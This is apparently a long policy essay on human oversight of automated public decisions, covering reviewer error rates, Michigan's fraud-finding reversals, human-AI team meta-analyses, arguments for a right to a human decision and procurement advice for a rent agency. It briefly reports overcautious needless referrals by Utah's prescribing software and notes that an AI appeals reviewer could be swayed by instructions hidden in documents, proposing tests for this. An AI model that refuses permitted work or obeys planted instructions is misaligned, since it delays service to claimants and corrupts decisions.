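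Green's conclusion is too broad to apply to every setting. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of the tool's errors. Most of his evidence also predates the language models that many organisations now use.

### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments have found that people follow wrong advice less often than the radiologists did, though each study counts errors differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an identification, then saw advice from an AI aid and could change their answer. One group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and the other 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The experiment could not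 measure how often reviewers miss a problem because the software doesn't flag it, which may be the more common failure in an office.

In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI advice improved participants' performance overall, but that they accepted harmful advice in about 7% of cases. They did not do so more often under time pressure, although there were too few such cases to rule out an effect. Time pressure may have made the resulting errors more serious.

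We can learn little from either experiment about how reviewers assess a written judgement with reasons attached. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) comes closer. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from one to five. They then saw scores and reasons from a judge built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, producing 26 usable planted errors. The experts' ratings of how much they agreed with the AI separated planted errors from sound scores fairly well. Given one of each, the sound score would receive the higher agreement rating about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

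The AI's help reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the scores that the researchers had not altered. The size of that gain is doubtful, because the researchers had consulted the AI's comments when deciding the right answers. The experts were also warned that the assistant could be wrong and told to verify its scores rather than copy them, and few clerks with a long queue work under such favourable conditions.

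Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received reports from a chatbot before seeing patients. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans between these doctors' clinical notes and those of colleagues who had no report, so the doctors do not seem to have simply copied the AI. But the trial did not test whether they would have noticed a wrong report.

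The experiments suggest that people catch a fair number of wrong outputs when they have time, expertise and a reason to be suspicious. The results don't support a fixed catch rate that an agency could use in planning. The 60% in the earlier example of a benefits agency is plausible, but so is a much lower rate.

### Corrections that stop halfway

After a reviewer reverses a decision, the correction still has to reach everyone who acted on the original decision. Researchers do not appear to have measured how often this happens, so the best available evidence is what happened after Michigan reversed its fraud findings.

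In 7.5% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had received relevant information after the original decision but did not take it into account until the mass review. Nothing in the process had made anyone reopen these cases when the information arrived.

The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but a refund does not repair all the harm. Bridge Michigan, a news outlet, described one accused woman who had declared bankruptcy and a man who had fallen behind on his bills. A bankruptcy court, landlord or credit agency may not learn that the state reversed its decision. The agency's announcement gave the number of reversals and the total refund, but did not mention informing anyone other than the claimants.

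Compensation took even longer. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share the $20 million settlement and could expect cheques in early 2024. In July 2024, almost nine years after it had stopped the automatic findings, the state was still asking for paperwork, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024). Michigan Public (2022) noted that the settlement excluded some wrongly accused people because it covered only those from whom the state had first taken money on or after a certain date. The number of people sharing the settlement was much smaller than the 44,000 reversed findings partly because some people had several cases and many had never paid the penalty. But a fraud finding can harm someone who never pays the penalty, for instance if she stops claiming benefits she is entitled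 to.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes "contamination", where an AI agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it in later steps, from cases where someone restores the system but misses the effects outside it. For example, after a claimant is cleared of fraud, an unemployment office's records might still mark her as a fraud risk, and her employer might still be deducting money from her pay. Correcting the records requires tracing data inside the agency, while stopping the deductions requires someone to contact the employer.

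### The errors reviewers add

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Whether they do more good than harm depends on how accurate the software is, and research on this is fairly extensive.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as most official decisions require.

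For human consideration, the relevant comparison is between software with a reviewer and software without one. The comparison with people alone matters when an office is deciding whether to give its staff software. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from the same research show that human involvement can raise or lower an AI's accuracy. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews lowered the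 AI's accuracy by overruling it when it was right.

Generative AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably contains little on the newest models. As models improve, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel reviews.

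*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, yet access to it improved doctors' scores little, if at all.

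Human review may still be worthwhile despite these averages. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, whereas a benefits reviewer can call the claimant and get information the software didn't have. The averages also count every error equally, though a wrongful refusal may do far more harm than a mistaken payment.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Let e be the share of the software's refusals that are wrong, c the share of wrong refusals that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct refusals that they mistakenly reverse. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

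c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals, 8% of which were wrong, reviewers corrected 480 errors and introduced 184 new ones. If better software reduced the share of wrong refusals to 1%, the same reviewers would correct 60 errors and introduce 198.

| Share of refusals wrong | Errors corrected | Errors added | Highest f at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 480 | 184 | 5.2% |
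| 3% | 180 | 194 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 0.6% |

The agency might still want the reviewers at a 1% error rate. They only review refusals, so every error they add is a mistaken payment. Before counting its cost, review is still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a mistaken payment. That ratio is easy to believe for a rent payment but harder to believe for a disputed parking refund.

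The case for human review is weaker where reviewers can also make a decision harsher. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant and often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score. An organisation could avoid some of this by allowing reviewers to soften an automated decision but requiring a fresh procedure to make it harsher.

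### Ways to make review better

One remedy is to have the reviewer reach a provisional decision before she sees the software's output. Green, though generally pessimistic about oversight, considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved results. The West Point participants and the experts in EduPanel also judged first, which may be one reason they resisted bad advice better than the radiologists. The drawback is that a clerk who decides a case from scratch takes as long as she would without the software, so an agency that requires this for every case saves little by automating. The agency could reserve the method for decisions with severe consequences, or use it on a random sample to learn how often the reviewer's independent judgment differs from the software's.

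Sending people only the uncertain cases costs much less, but it depends on the software identifying those cases correctly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agency choosing between them on accuracy alone would miss a large difference in staffing. This approach might not have helped in Michigan, because the averaging of wages was a fixed rule that produced a definite answer every time, so there may have been no uncertainty to detect.

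Flagging uncertain cases can also hurt some of the people it should protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a lender whose model flags uncertain predictions for a loan officer. If the prediction favours an applicant from a group the model has little data on, the officer may overrule it out of prejudice, leaving the applicant worse off than with the model alone. If the prediction is against the applicant, the officer may contribute information the model lacks, or may just agree. A lender could reduce the risk by sending only uncertain refusals to a person.

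Reviewers also do better with evidence they can check. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that links each recommendation to the relevant passage or table in the case file. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed debt cases with or without it. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement and 25.9% faster. The students had more time and resources than court staff. The study also compared aided students with unaided ones, not with the assistant alone, so it doesn't establish that the students improved on the AI. Oesterling and colleagues noted that even a misleading explanation can raise trust, so a link to the source may be safer than an explanation. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI that was usually right, warns that it is difficult to give them meaningful help.

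Finally, an organisation can give the person a different task from the software's. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled separate parts of the work, though they caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference. In an unemployment office, software could compare wage records while a clerk asks the claimant about dates and intentions, information that proved decisive in many of the Michigan reversals.

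### False legitimacy and Green's proposal

Green's second objection is that a reviewer who misses most errors can do harm, because her presence can persuade officials to adopt a system they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had serious doubts about a commercial risk score called COMPAS but let judges consider it in sentencing, partly because they kept their discretion. Green points out a contradiction in the ruling. The court wanted the score to improve sentences, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score.

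The reviewer may also take the blame for an automated error. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked more carefully, but senior officials had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

Green supports this objection with individual cases, and it is hard to know how many agencies would have abandoned a system if they could not promise oversight. But it is plausible that promising oversight lets agencies keep systems they would otherwise abandon, which matters for any rule that treats the presence of a reviewer as a reason to permit automation.

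He proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in a written report why it suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would run experiments on how people use the algorithm, first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would review the report, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval. After that, it would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

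Requiring a test of human review before launch is sensible for a state benefits system, but such a test has limits. Participants know they are being watched, and researchers usually plant many errors so that they have something to count. A clerk on her four-hundredth file of the week, with one error in every hundred files, works under different conditions. Monitoring after launch is therefore at least as important as the experiment. A small employer buying screening software could hardly do either on its own, so the developer would have to supply some of the evidence.

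Green would also let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone if the task requires no real discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, because too much human intervention could make the decisions worse. If the agency can't show that oversight works and doesn't trust the algorithm alone, he would keep the algorithm out of the decision. An agency already running such a system should not respond to a failed test by dismissing its reviewers and continuing to use the faulty system, because that would remove the few corrections people were getting.

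### Which premises hold

The share of errors that human review corrects is the product of several other shares. Suppose reviewers could recognise 90% of a system's errors, 10% of the people affected appeal, reviewers correct 75% of the recognisable errors they see, and 90% of corrections take full effect. Review would then fully correct only about 6% of the errors. If every adverse decision went to a reviewer automatically, but reviewers were more rushed and corrected only 60% of the recognisable errors, the figure would be about 49%.

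When review depends on appeals, the usual reason errors go uncorrected is that they never reach a person. An organisation can make sure they do by reviewing adverse decisions without waiting for a complaint. Reviewers can recognise mistakes of fact and procedure if they can obtain information the software lacked and question the rules it applied, but they cannot recognise errors in individual predictions.

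Reviewers disagree with wrong outputs often enough to be useful if they have time and relevant expertise, and form their own view before they see the result. Without those conditions, an organisation shouldn't rely on reviewers to correct errors. Whether corrections take full effect is largely unknown, and Michigan's experience gives little reason to assume they do unless someone is responsible for following each one through.

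The benefits of human review outweigh the errors it introduces when the software is often wrong, when the reviewer has information the software lacks, or when a wrongful refusal is much worse than a mistaken approval. When accurate software makes low-stakes decisions from complete information, a reviewer is likely to make the results slightly worse, so human review needs a justification other than error correction.

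## Whether people are owed a human decision

When software correctly refuses someone a benefit, she may still feel that a person should have decided. If she is right, organisations need people in the process even where those people correct few errors. Four arguments could support her view: a decision by a machine may offend her dignity, someone may need to answer for the decision, she may need to be heard by someone who can change it, and she may be unable to use the automated route at all.

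The best-known case against her is *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Huq considers governments that use machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases, to allocate benefits and burdens. He points out that people already shape such software when they design it, so a right to a human decision adds something only if a person exercises judgement after the software has classified someone. His argument is therefore against a right to human consideration, and much of it does not apply to human alternatives and fallbacks.

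### Dignity

The dignity argument is that whoever decides about someone's life should be able to understand what the decision will mean to that person, and that software lacks this understanding, so a human should decide. Solove and Matsumi (2023) make a similar case in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They respond to those who would automate decisions because people decide badly, and argue that decisions about people involve "special emotional and moral considerations".

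The argument for a human decision is weak where it assumes that the decision-maker will use her capacity to understand. Huq describes officials who rank people in a hurry, air their flaws in front of strangers or dislike them. He suggests that welfare applicants, who often face stigma, might find software less humiliating, and mentions a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The law professor Cary Coglianese adds in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that people who now wait years for a hearing may prefer an automated one.

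These examples show that a human decision can be undignified, but not that an automated one is respectful, since software can spare a claimant embarrassment without anyone understanding her situation. A human alternative suits both claimants who dread talking to a clerk and those who would rather do that than fill in a form, because each can choose. Compulsory human review would let a stranger see the file of a claimant who had hoped to avoid that.

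Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" that the next generation won't share. He may be right, but an agency has to serve the people who apply now, and a preference can be a good reason to offer a choice even if it is too weak to support a right.

The argument is stronger when a decision assigns blame. Huq accepts that statistics about similar people can support a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay, but says they are a poorer basis for finding that someone did something. The statistics would be the same whether or not the person did it. He treats this mainly as a problem for the state, because penalties based on such evidence deter less. But an honest claimant also has a complaint if an agency calls her a cheat because people with similar records often cheat. She is owed evidence about her own conduct, which software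 can sometimes supply. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) defends a related right for people whom a general pattern doesn't fit, and that right doesn't have to involve a human decision-maker either.

Huq also makes a large exception for decisions with an ethical element, which he considers unsuitable for machines and thinks include many questions that courts resolve. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, likewise disputes that AI should judge people merely because it can write like a judge. Language models now discuss ethics fluently, so the technical part of this objection has weakened. A community may still want its own members to decide whom to imprison or whose children to take away. In those cases, the dignity argument supports having a person judge the case before the decision takes effect.

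### Answerability

One argument that a person must make the decision is that anyone who uses power over others should be able to explain why and take the blame if they were wrong. Software can print reasons, but nobody can discipline it or vote it out of office.

Huq replies that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that designers choose a system's goals and data deliberately, so its reasons exist before it is used on any claim. Neither point helps someone who has lost her rent money. Knowing why a designer included a variable wouldn't tell her why her claim failed.

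A better objection is that the head of an agency can answer for a system without deciding every case, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Involving a person in each case can even obscure who is responsible, as it did after the mistaken face-recognition arrest in Detroit.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, in which an AI tool reads the hearing transcript and evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee signs the decision if she agrees. If she doesn't, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who has spent five minutes on a case may be able to defend the decision only by repeating the tool's reasons. She also has an incentive to agree, because only disagreement leads to an investigation.

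The state could meet the demand for answerability with fewer signatures by naming an official who is responsible for the tool and having referees write their own reasons when a claimant asks for them. In 21 interviews by Yurrita et al. (2025), people wanted clear responsibility along with help in understanding and contesting decisions. The argument therefore supports human consideration on request and a named person who must start the fallback when the system goes wrong.

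### Contestation

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), law professors Kaminski and Urban make the fullest case for letting people challenge automated decisions. They base it on due process, the principle in US law that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. They observe that US proposals relied mostly on system-wide measures such as audits, and want an individual right as well.

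Kaminski and Urban describe four models of contestation, which vary in how much they use fixed rules or flexible standards and how much they emphasise procedure or substantive rights. One of their examples is the US law on credit card billing, which lets a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. Card issuers handle huge numbers of transactions, so volume alone doesn't make contestation impractical.

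*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to value a challenge: it can correct errors, and it treats the person as someone whose view counts. Both require a listener who can change the result in response to what the person says. A claimant who presents a payslip to someone without that power only appears to take part. But the listener needs to be human only if we also assume that only people can respond to new arguments. Psyche's essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives this assumption as a ground for human appeal, then questions whether such appeals work.

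Huq tests the argument on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that Taylor's case is troubling but doubts that a general right of review would help people like her. Whether people appeal may depend more on their wealth and education than on the merits of their case, and reviewers can't easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. If the law fixes the relevant facts in advance, as a speed limit does, new reasons can't matter. The agency might also do more good by spending the money on repairing the system instead of on single cases.

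If poorer people appeal less, the agency can help them appeal or review their cases without requiring an appeal. People can still dispute the facts under a fixed rule. A driver can't argue that 60 was a reasonable speed, but she can show that the camera misread her number plate. Huq notes that criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions as unavoidable, but those courts still hear appeals. He allows that individual reviews may help diagnose faults in a system, which is a good reason to fund both reviews and repairs to the system.

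His objection is stronger against relying on appeals to expose unfair patterns, because each applicant sees only her own refusal. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* addresses this by calling for rights that let affected groups contest a system together.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees with Huq about the right but not about the remedy. He concludes that the European right "has failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity, and wants the law to strengthen people's agency through other mechanisms as well as humans in the loop. A right to contest could be one of these mechanisms, since it lets the affected person act, rather than only adding an official to the process.

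### Access

The access argument assumes only that people who can't use the automated route are still entitled to the service, and that a human route would let them get it. The first assumption is hard to deny for public benefits. The second depends on how each route is set up, because a telephone line with automatic translation might reach more people than an office two hours away. But designers can't foresee every obstacle, and a clerk can deal with the ones they missed.

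US law has long recognised a version of this argument. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about ending welfare payments, the Supreme Court held that a hearing must suit the capacities and circumstances of the people it is for. Written submissions were unrealistic for many recipients because they could not write well enough. Bellovin's *Contestability* applies the case to automated government decisions.

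Huq's objections hardly affect the argument from access, because they concern people the software has already classified. An applicant who can't get past the login page gets no benefit from even a perfectly accurate system. Access is therefore the strongest of the four grounds. It supports offering a human alternative, and a staffed fallback during an outage, but it gives no reason for a human to review claims from people who used the website easily.

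Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to describe elites' ability to get human treatment while everyone else deals with machines, with examples from legal services and online content moderation. A human alternative meant to secure access has to be free, because if organisations sell human attention as a premium service, it will go to people who are probably the least likely to be shut out.

### Do people find human decisions fairer?

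People generally rate human decisions as fairer than algorithmic ones. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had US participants read about a man who sought a refund, bail or a lighter sentence and lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both the person and the algorithm as highly competent.

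In a first experiment with 1,710 people, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.58 points in a second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case. Both differences are modest. In the first experiment, the setting mattered more than who decided, since participants rated a human bail decision about one point fairer than a human decision on the refund.

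In the second experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30, with no clear difference in these effects between human and algorithmic decisions. Together they roughly equal the 0.58-point gap between judges and algorithms, so an algorithm that offers both would seem about as fair as a judge who offers neither. A judge who also offers both would still seem fairer. Whether these features close the gap in practice depends on how people are treated now, and many benefits claimants get neither a hearing nor clear reasons from human officials.

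The Nation (2026) argued that robot judges can't make people feel heard, because they compute rather than deliberate. Yet the participants thought a hearing made the procedure fairer even when the man spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. They were reading about a stranger, though, and someone who had pleaded with a computer and lost might feel differently.

An exploratory analysis suggested that the gap came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the decision-maker understood the man. This finding is tentative because the researchers could not assign those beliefs at random. If it is correct, the gap is weak evidence for the dignity argument and may shrink as people learn that software is accurate.

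Adding a human reviewer can close the gap in perceived fairness between algorithmic and human decisions. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with 7,651 participants that people rated an algorithm's recommendation with human review as fair as a purely human decision, even when the reviewer barely looked at it. Review closed the gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones.

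Perceived fairness is useful because people may be more willing to obey a decision if they think the procedure was fair. But if a cursory review satisfies people as much as a careful one, their satisfaction is not evidence that the review is genuine. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that a nominal reviewer can make a flawed system seem legitimate.

### When the machine is more accurate

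Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". By this he means that the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. His meaning is broader than the statistical one, in which a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people it rates at 20% risk go on to do what it predicts. He leaves the details for later work.

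Such a right would encourage agencies to fix a fault for everyone, including people who never complain. But it would be hard for one person to use, because she can't tell from a single refusal whether a system is well calibrated. She would depend on someone else to test it on thousands of cases.

The proposal is most attractive when the system is better than the people who would review it. In early 2026 the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a hypothetical car-accident case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so about half the time. The case had a clear legal answer, and some judges may have departed from the law to reach a result they thought fairer. But many routine claims also have a clear legal answer, and a benefits agency's reviewers have less training than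 federal judges.

Suppose an agency's software decides 2% of claims wrongly and its clerks would decide 8% wrongly. If clerks decided all 10,000 claims in a year, the agency would make 800 mistakes instead of 200. Dignity or answerability would have to be worth 600 extra wrong decisions, many of which would affect people who never wanted a clerk. Having clerks decide every claim is very hard to defend when the claims depend on facts and fixed rules.

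Offering a human alternative would cause far fewer extra mistakes than having clerks decide every case. If 3% of 10,000 applicants chose a clerk, those 300 people would face about 24 mistakes instead of the six they would face with the automated system. Someone who knows the odds can reasonably accept that risk. However, some of the mistakes would be payments to people who don't qualify, which taxpayers would bear.

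Human consideration on request can also be justified, even though the software makes fewer errors. The clerks' 8% error rate applies when they decide from the same file as the software, but a claimant who appeals may bring new information. The agency could let clerks reverse a decision only if they identify a specific mistake or new evidence, so that they don't simply replace a better judgement with their own.

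Huq's evidence on sentencing supports a limit like this. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, almost doubling in some places. However, the guidelines were a simple written formula, and sentences can be consistent but too harsh. The evidence is a reason to be wary of open-ended discretion, but it is less relevant to a clerk who corrects a factual mistake.

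### Could a second AI do the reviewing?

An agency with accurate software and mediocre human reviewers might use a second AI system to decide appeals. That system would need to be independent of the first, with a different developer, different data sources where possible, and no access to the first system's conclusion. Even then, if both systems use the same incorrect wage record, they will probably both get the case wrong.

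A second AI could satisfy much of the contestation argument. A conventional risk model takes a fixed set of inputs, but a language model can read a claimant's letter, ask her a question and change the result. It is hard to ensure that only good arguments affect the outcome, because the model might also respond to confident phrasing or to instructions hidden in a document. The agency could test for this by submitting pairs of appeals that differ only in one decisive piece of evidence, which should get different results, and pairs that differ only in style, which should get the same result.

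The second AI could also check refusals that nobody appeals. In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals, 800 of them wrong, suppose it disagrees with 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. It would send 940 cases to staff. If staff spent an hour on each case and corrected 75% of the errors among them, they would correct 360, compared with 60 through appeals. Each correction would take about 2.6 hours of staff time, compared with 6.9 when staff read every refusal. But if the two systems shared most of their mistakes and the second caught only 10% of the wrong refusals, staff would correct just 60, the same number as through appeals.

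| Argument | Arrangement it supports | Would a second AI satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Human alternative; human consideration beforehand for decisions that condemn or weigh values | No |
| Answerability | Human consideration on request; a named person in charge of the fallback | Only if an official accepts responsibility and can explain the result |
| Contestation | Consideration on request by a reviewer who can change the result | Largely, if it responds to new evidence and resists manipulation |
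| Access | Human alternative; staffed fallback in an outage | Only for people who can reach and use it |

None of the arguments requires a person to review every decision before it takes effect. The argument from contestation comes closest to requiring this when a mistake would do serious harm before an appeal could finish. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court required the state to offer a hearing before it stopped welfare payments, because a recipient who was wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while she waited. The state did not have to hold a hearing unless the recipient asked for one. An agency could apply the same rule to automated decisions by continuing to pay anyone who challenges a cut until a reviewer has heard her case.

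## What the requirement demands at each stage of the lifecycle

An agency can keep paying people while they challenge a cut only if its software allows payments to continue after an automated decision to stop them. Staff have to request that feature before the agency buys the software and check after each update that it still works. People use most human alternatives, consideration and fallbacks while the system is running, but staff likewise have to prepare them long before then and keep some going after the system closes.

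Suppose a state agency pays a monthly supplement to tenants who can't afford their rent. It receives 2,000 applications a month and refuses about 500. It is considering software that would read each tenant's documents, compare them with wage records, and approve or refuse the application.

### Deciding whether to automate

The agency should first measure how well its caseworkers make these decisions, because that will be much harder once they have left. It could draw 400 recent decisions, half of them refusals, and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the original result. It should also record how long applicants wait, how many give up partway and how many appeals succeed. Suppose 6% of the refusals are wrong and the average applicant waits 19 days. The agency would need those figures to tell later whether the software had improved the service, or whether people who chose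 a caseworker were waiting longer than before.

The figures may also show that automating the decision is a poor idea. If applicants spend 14 of the 19 days waiting for their landlords to confirm the rent, they would still wait two weeks even if software decided in seconds, and an online form for landlords might help more.

The agency could also automate only approvals and leave every refusal to a caseworker. If the software approved about as many people as staff do now, it would handle three-quarters of the applications. The White House guidance allows this, because it calls for human consideration before high-risk decisions but doesn't stop software from providing positive outcomes directly.

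If the agency decides to let the software propose refusals too, it has to choose how much of the old process to keep. In this example, it keeps the paper form, a counter in each local office and twelve caseworkers to handle paper applications, review refusals and take over during software outages. The head of the agency should sign a dated record of the measurements, the options considered and the cost of the human route. The developer can help with the estimates but shouldn't make the decision, since it wants to sell the software. If the agency skips this stage, the human route will consist of whatever remains after the staff cuts.

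### Designing the hand-offs

The software needs a hand-off point to a person wherever an applicant could otherwise get stuck. She might fail the identity check, upload a document the software can't read, have a payslip that conflicts with the wage records, or ask for a person. Each hand-off needs a time limit and a team to receive the case, and the team should get the documents she has supplied.

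Designers can easily provide human help for difficult decisions but forget the steps that come before them. Since January 2026, Utah has run a pilot in which Doctronic's software handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. Under the company's proposal in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), clinically complex cases go to a doctor. But if the software can't identify the patient or read her prescription details, she gets a message that it can't help and an email address for technical support. The state's letter to its medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), adds that patients can always request a doctor's review. A patient can also go back to whoever first prescribed the medicine, whereas a tenant who fails an identity check has no other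 agency to ask.

Some hand-offs depend on how confident the software is. If the agency sent caseworkers every decision with a confidence score below 90%, they might receive 300 cases a month, or 600 if it raised the threshold to 95%. At 45 minutes a case, that is 225 or 450 hours of work, so the agency should choose the threshold itself and not accept the developer's default. It also has to check that the scores are calibrated for its own cases.

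Five months of results from Doctronic's pilot illustrate the trade-off. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious, and they wanted more information in 9% of the cases where the software recommended renewal. So the software referred about 9% of all requests needlessly and recommended renewal too readily for about 6%. A stricter threshold would probably reduce the hasty recommendations but increase the needless referrals. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, which is reasonable while doctors read every request anyway. At the rent agency, each needless referral would lengthen the queue for tenants who need a caseworker.

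When a caseworker reverses a refusal, a single action should update every linked record. These might include the payment file, the debt ledger and the records of a food assistance programme that copies its eligibility data from the rent agency. The developer can build those links only if the agency gives it a complete list of where each decision is sent. For records outside the agency's control, such as a landlord's, the software should create a task for a named member of staff.

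Reviewers also need a log they can read. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision point, which is a good start, but thousands of lines of technical output would be little use to a caseworker with 45 minutes to review a case. She needs something more like this: monthly income $2,600, taken from a payslip dated 4 March; limit for a household of three, $2,450; refused by version 2.3. She can then open the payslip and find the mistake if it covers five weeks instead of a month.

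The developer builds these features, but the agency has to specify them, preferably with help from the caseworkers who will use them. The signed specification and the list of linked records show what the agency asked for. If the agency leaves this until after launch, caseworkers may be able to see that a refusal is wrong but have no way to reverse it.

### Buying the system

Caseworkers will depend on information that only the developer has. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly requires developers to give deployers a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses, and to describe the kinds of data used to train it, as far as they know. Developers must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, disclose the system's known limitations and give notice of material updates. If a developer withholds information that a deployer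 needs for its notices to the public, it must tell the deployer that it is doing so.

A rent agency in Colorado couldn't safely rely on these duties alone. The law covers decisions about public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado" and doesn't specify whether a state agency is one. If it isn't, the developer might not have to give the agency any of this information. The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention, including identity verification, so it appears not to cover identity checks like the one in Colorado's unemployment system.

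The agency can fill most of the gaps in the contract.

| What the agency needs | Developer's duty under Colorado's law | What to add to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for reviewers | Instructions for meaningful human review, where applicable | A trial of the instructions by the agency's caseworkers before it accepts the system |
| Known weaknesses | Known limitations, risks and circumstances in which not to use the system | Error rates for the kinds of applicant the agency serves |
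| Warning of changes | Notice of material updates within a reasonable time | Notice 30 days beforehand, with a right to delay the update |
| Power to correct decisions | None | Tools to reverse a decision, pause all refusals and return to the previous version |
| Access to old decisions | The developer keeps its own compliance records for three years | A readable copy of every decision, which the agency keeps when the contract ends |

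Some developers will resist giving agencies the right to delay updates, because supporting several versions costs them money. A small agency may have to accept a shorter delay or join with other agencies to get better terms. Developers may also refuse to reveal how the software works. The White House suggested limited waivers of confidentiality for systems in sensitive domains, with measures to protect trade secrets.

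The agency should involve a caseworker in choosing the software. She could ask each bidder to reverse a refusal during the demonstration and show what happens to the payment. The contract and the documents the developer delivers prove what the agency obtained. If nobody checks these things before the agency signs, it may discover during its first appeal that the software can't show why it refused someone, and have to pay extra for that feature.

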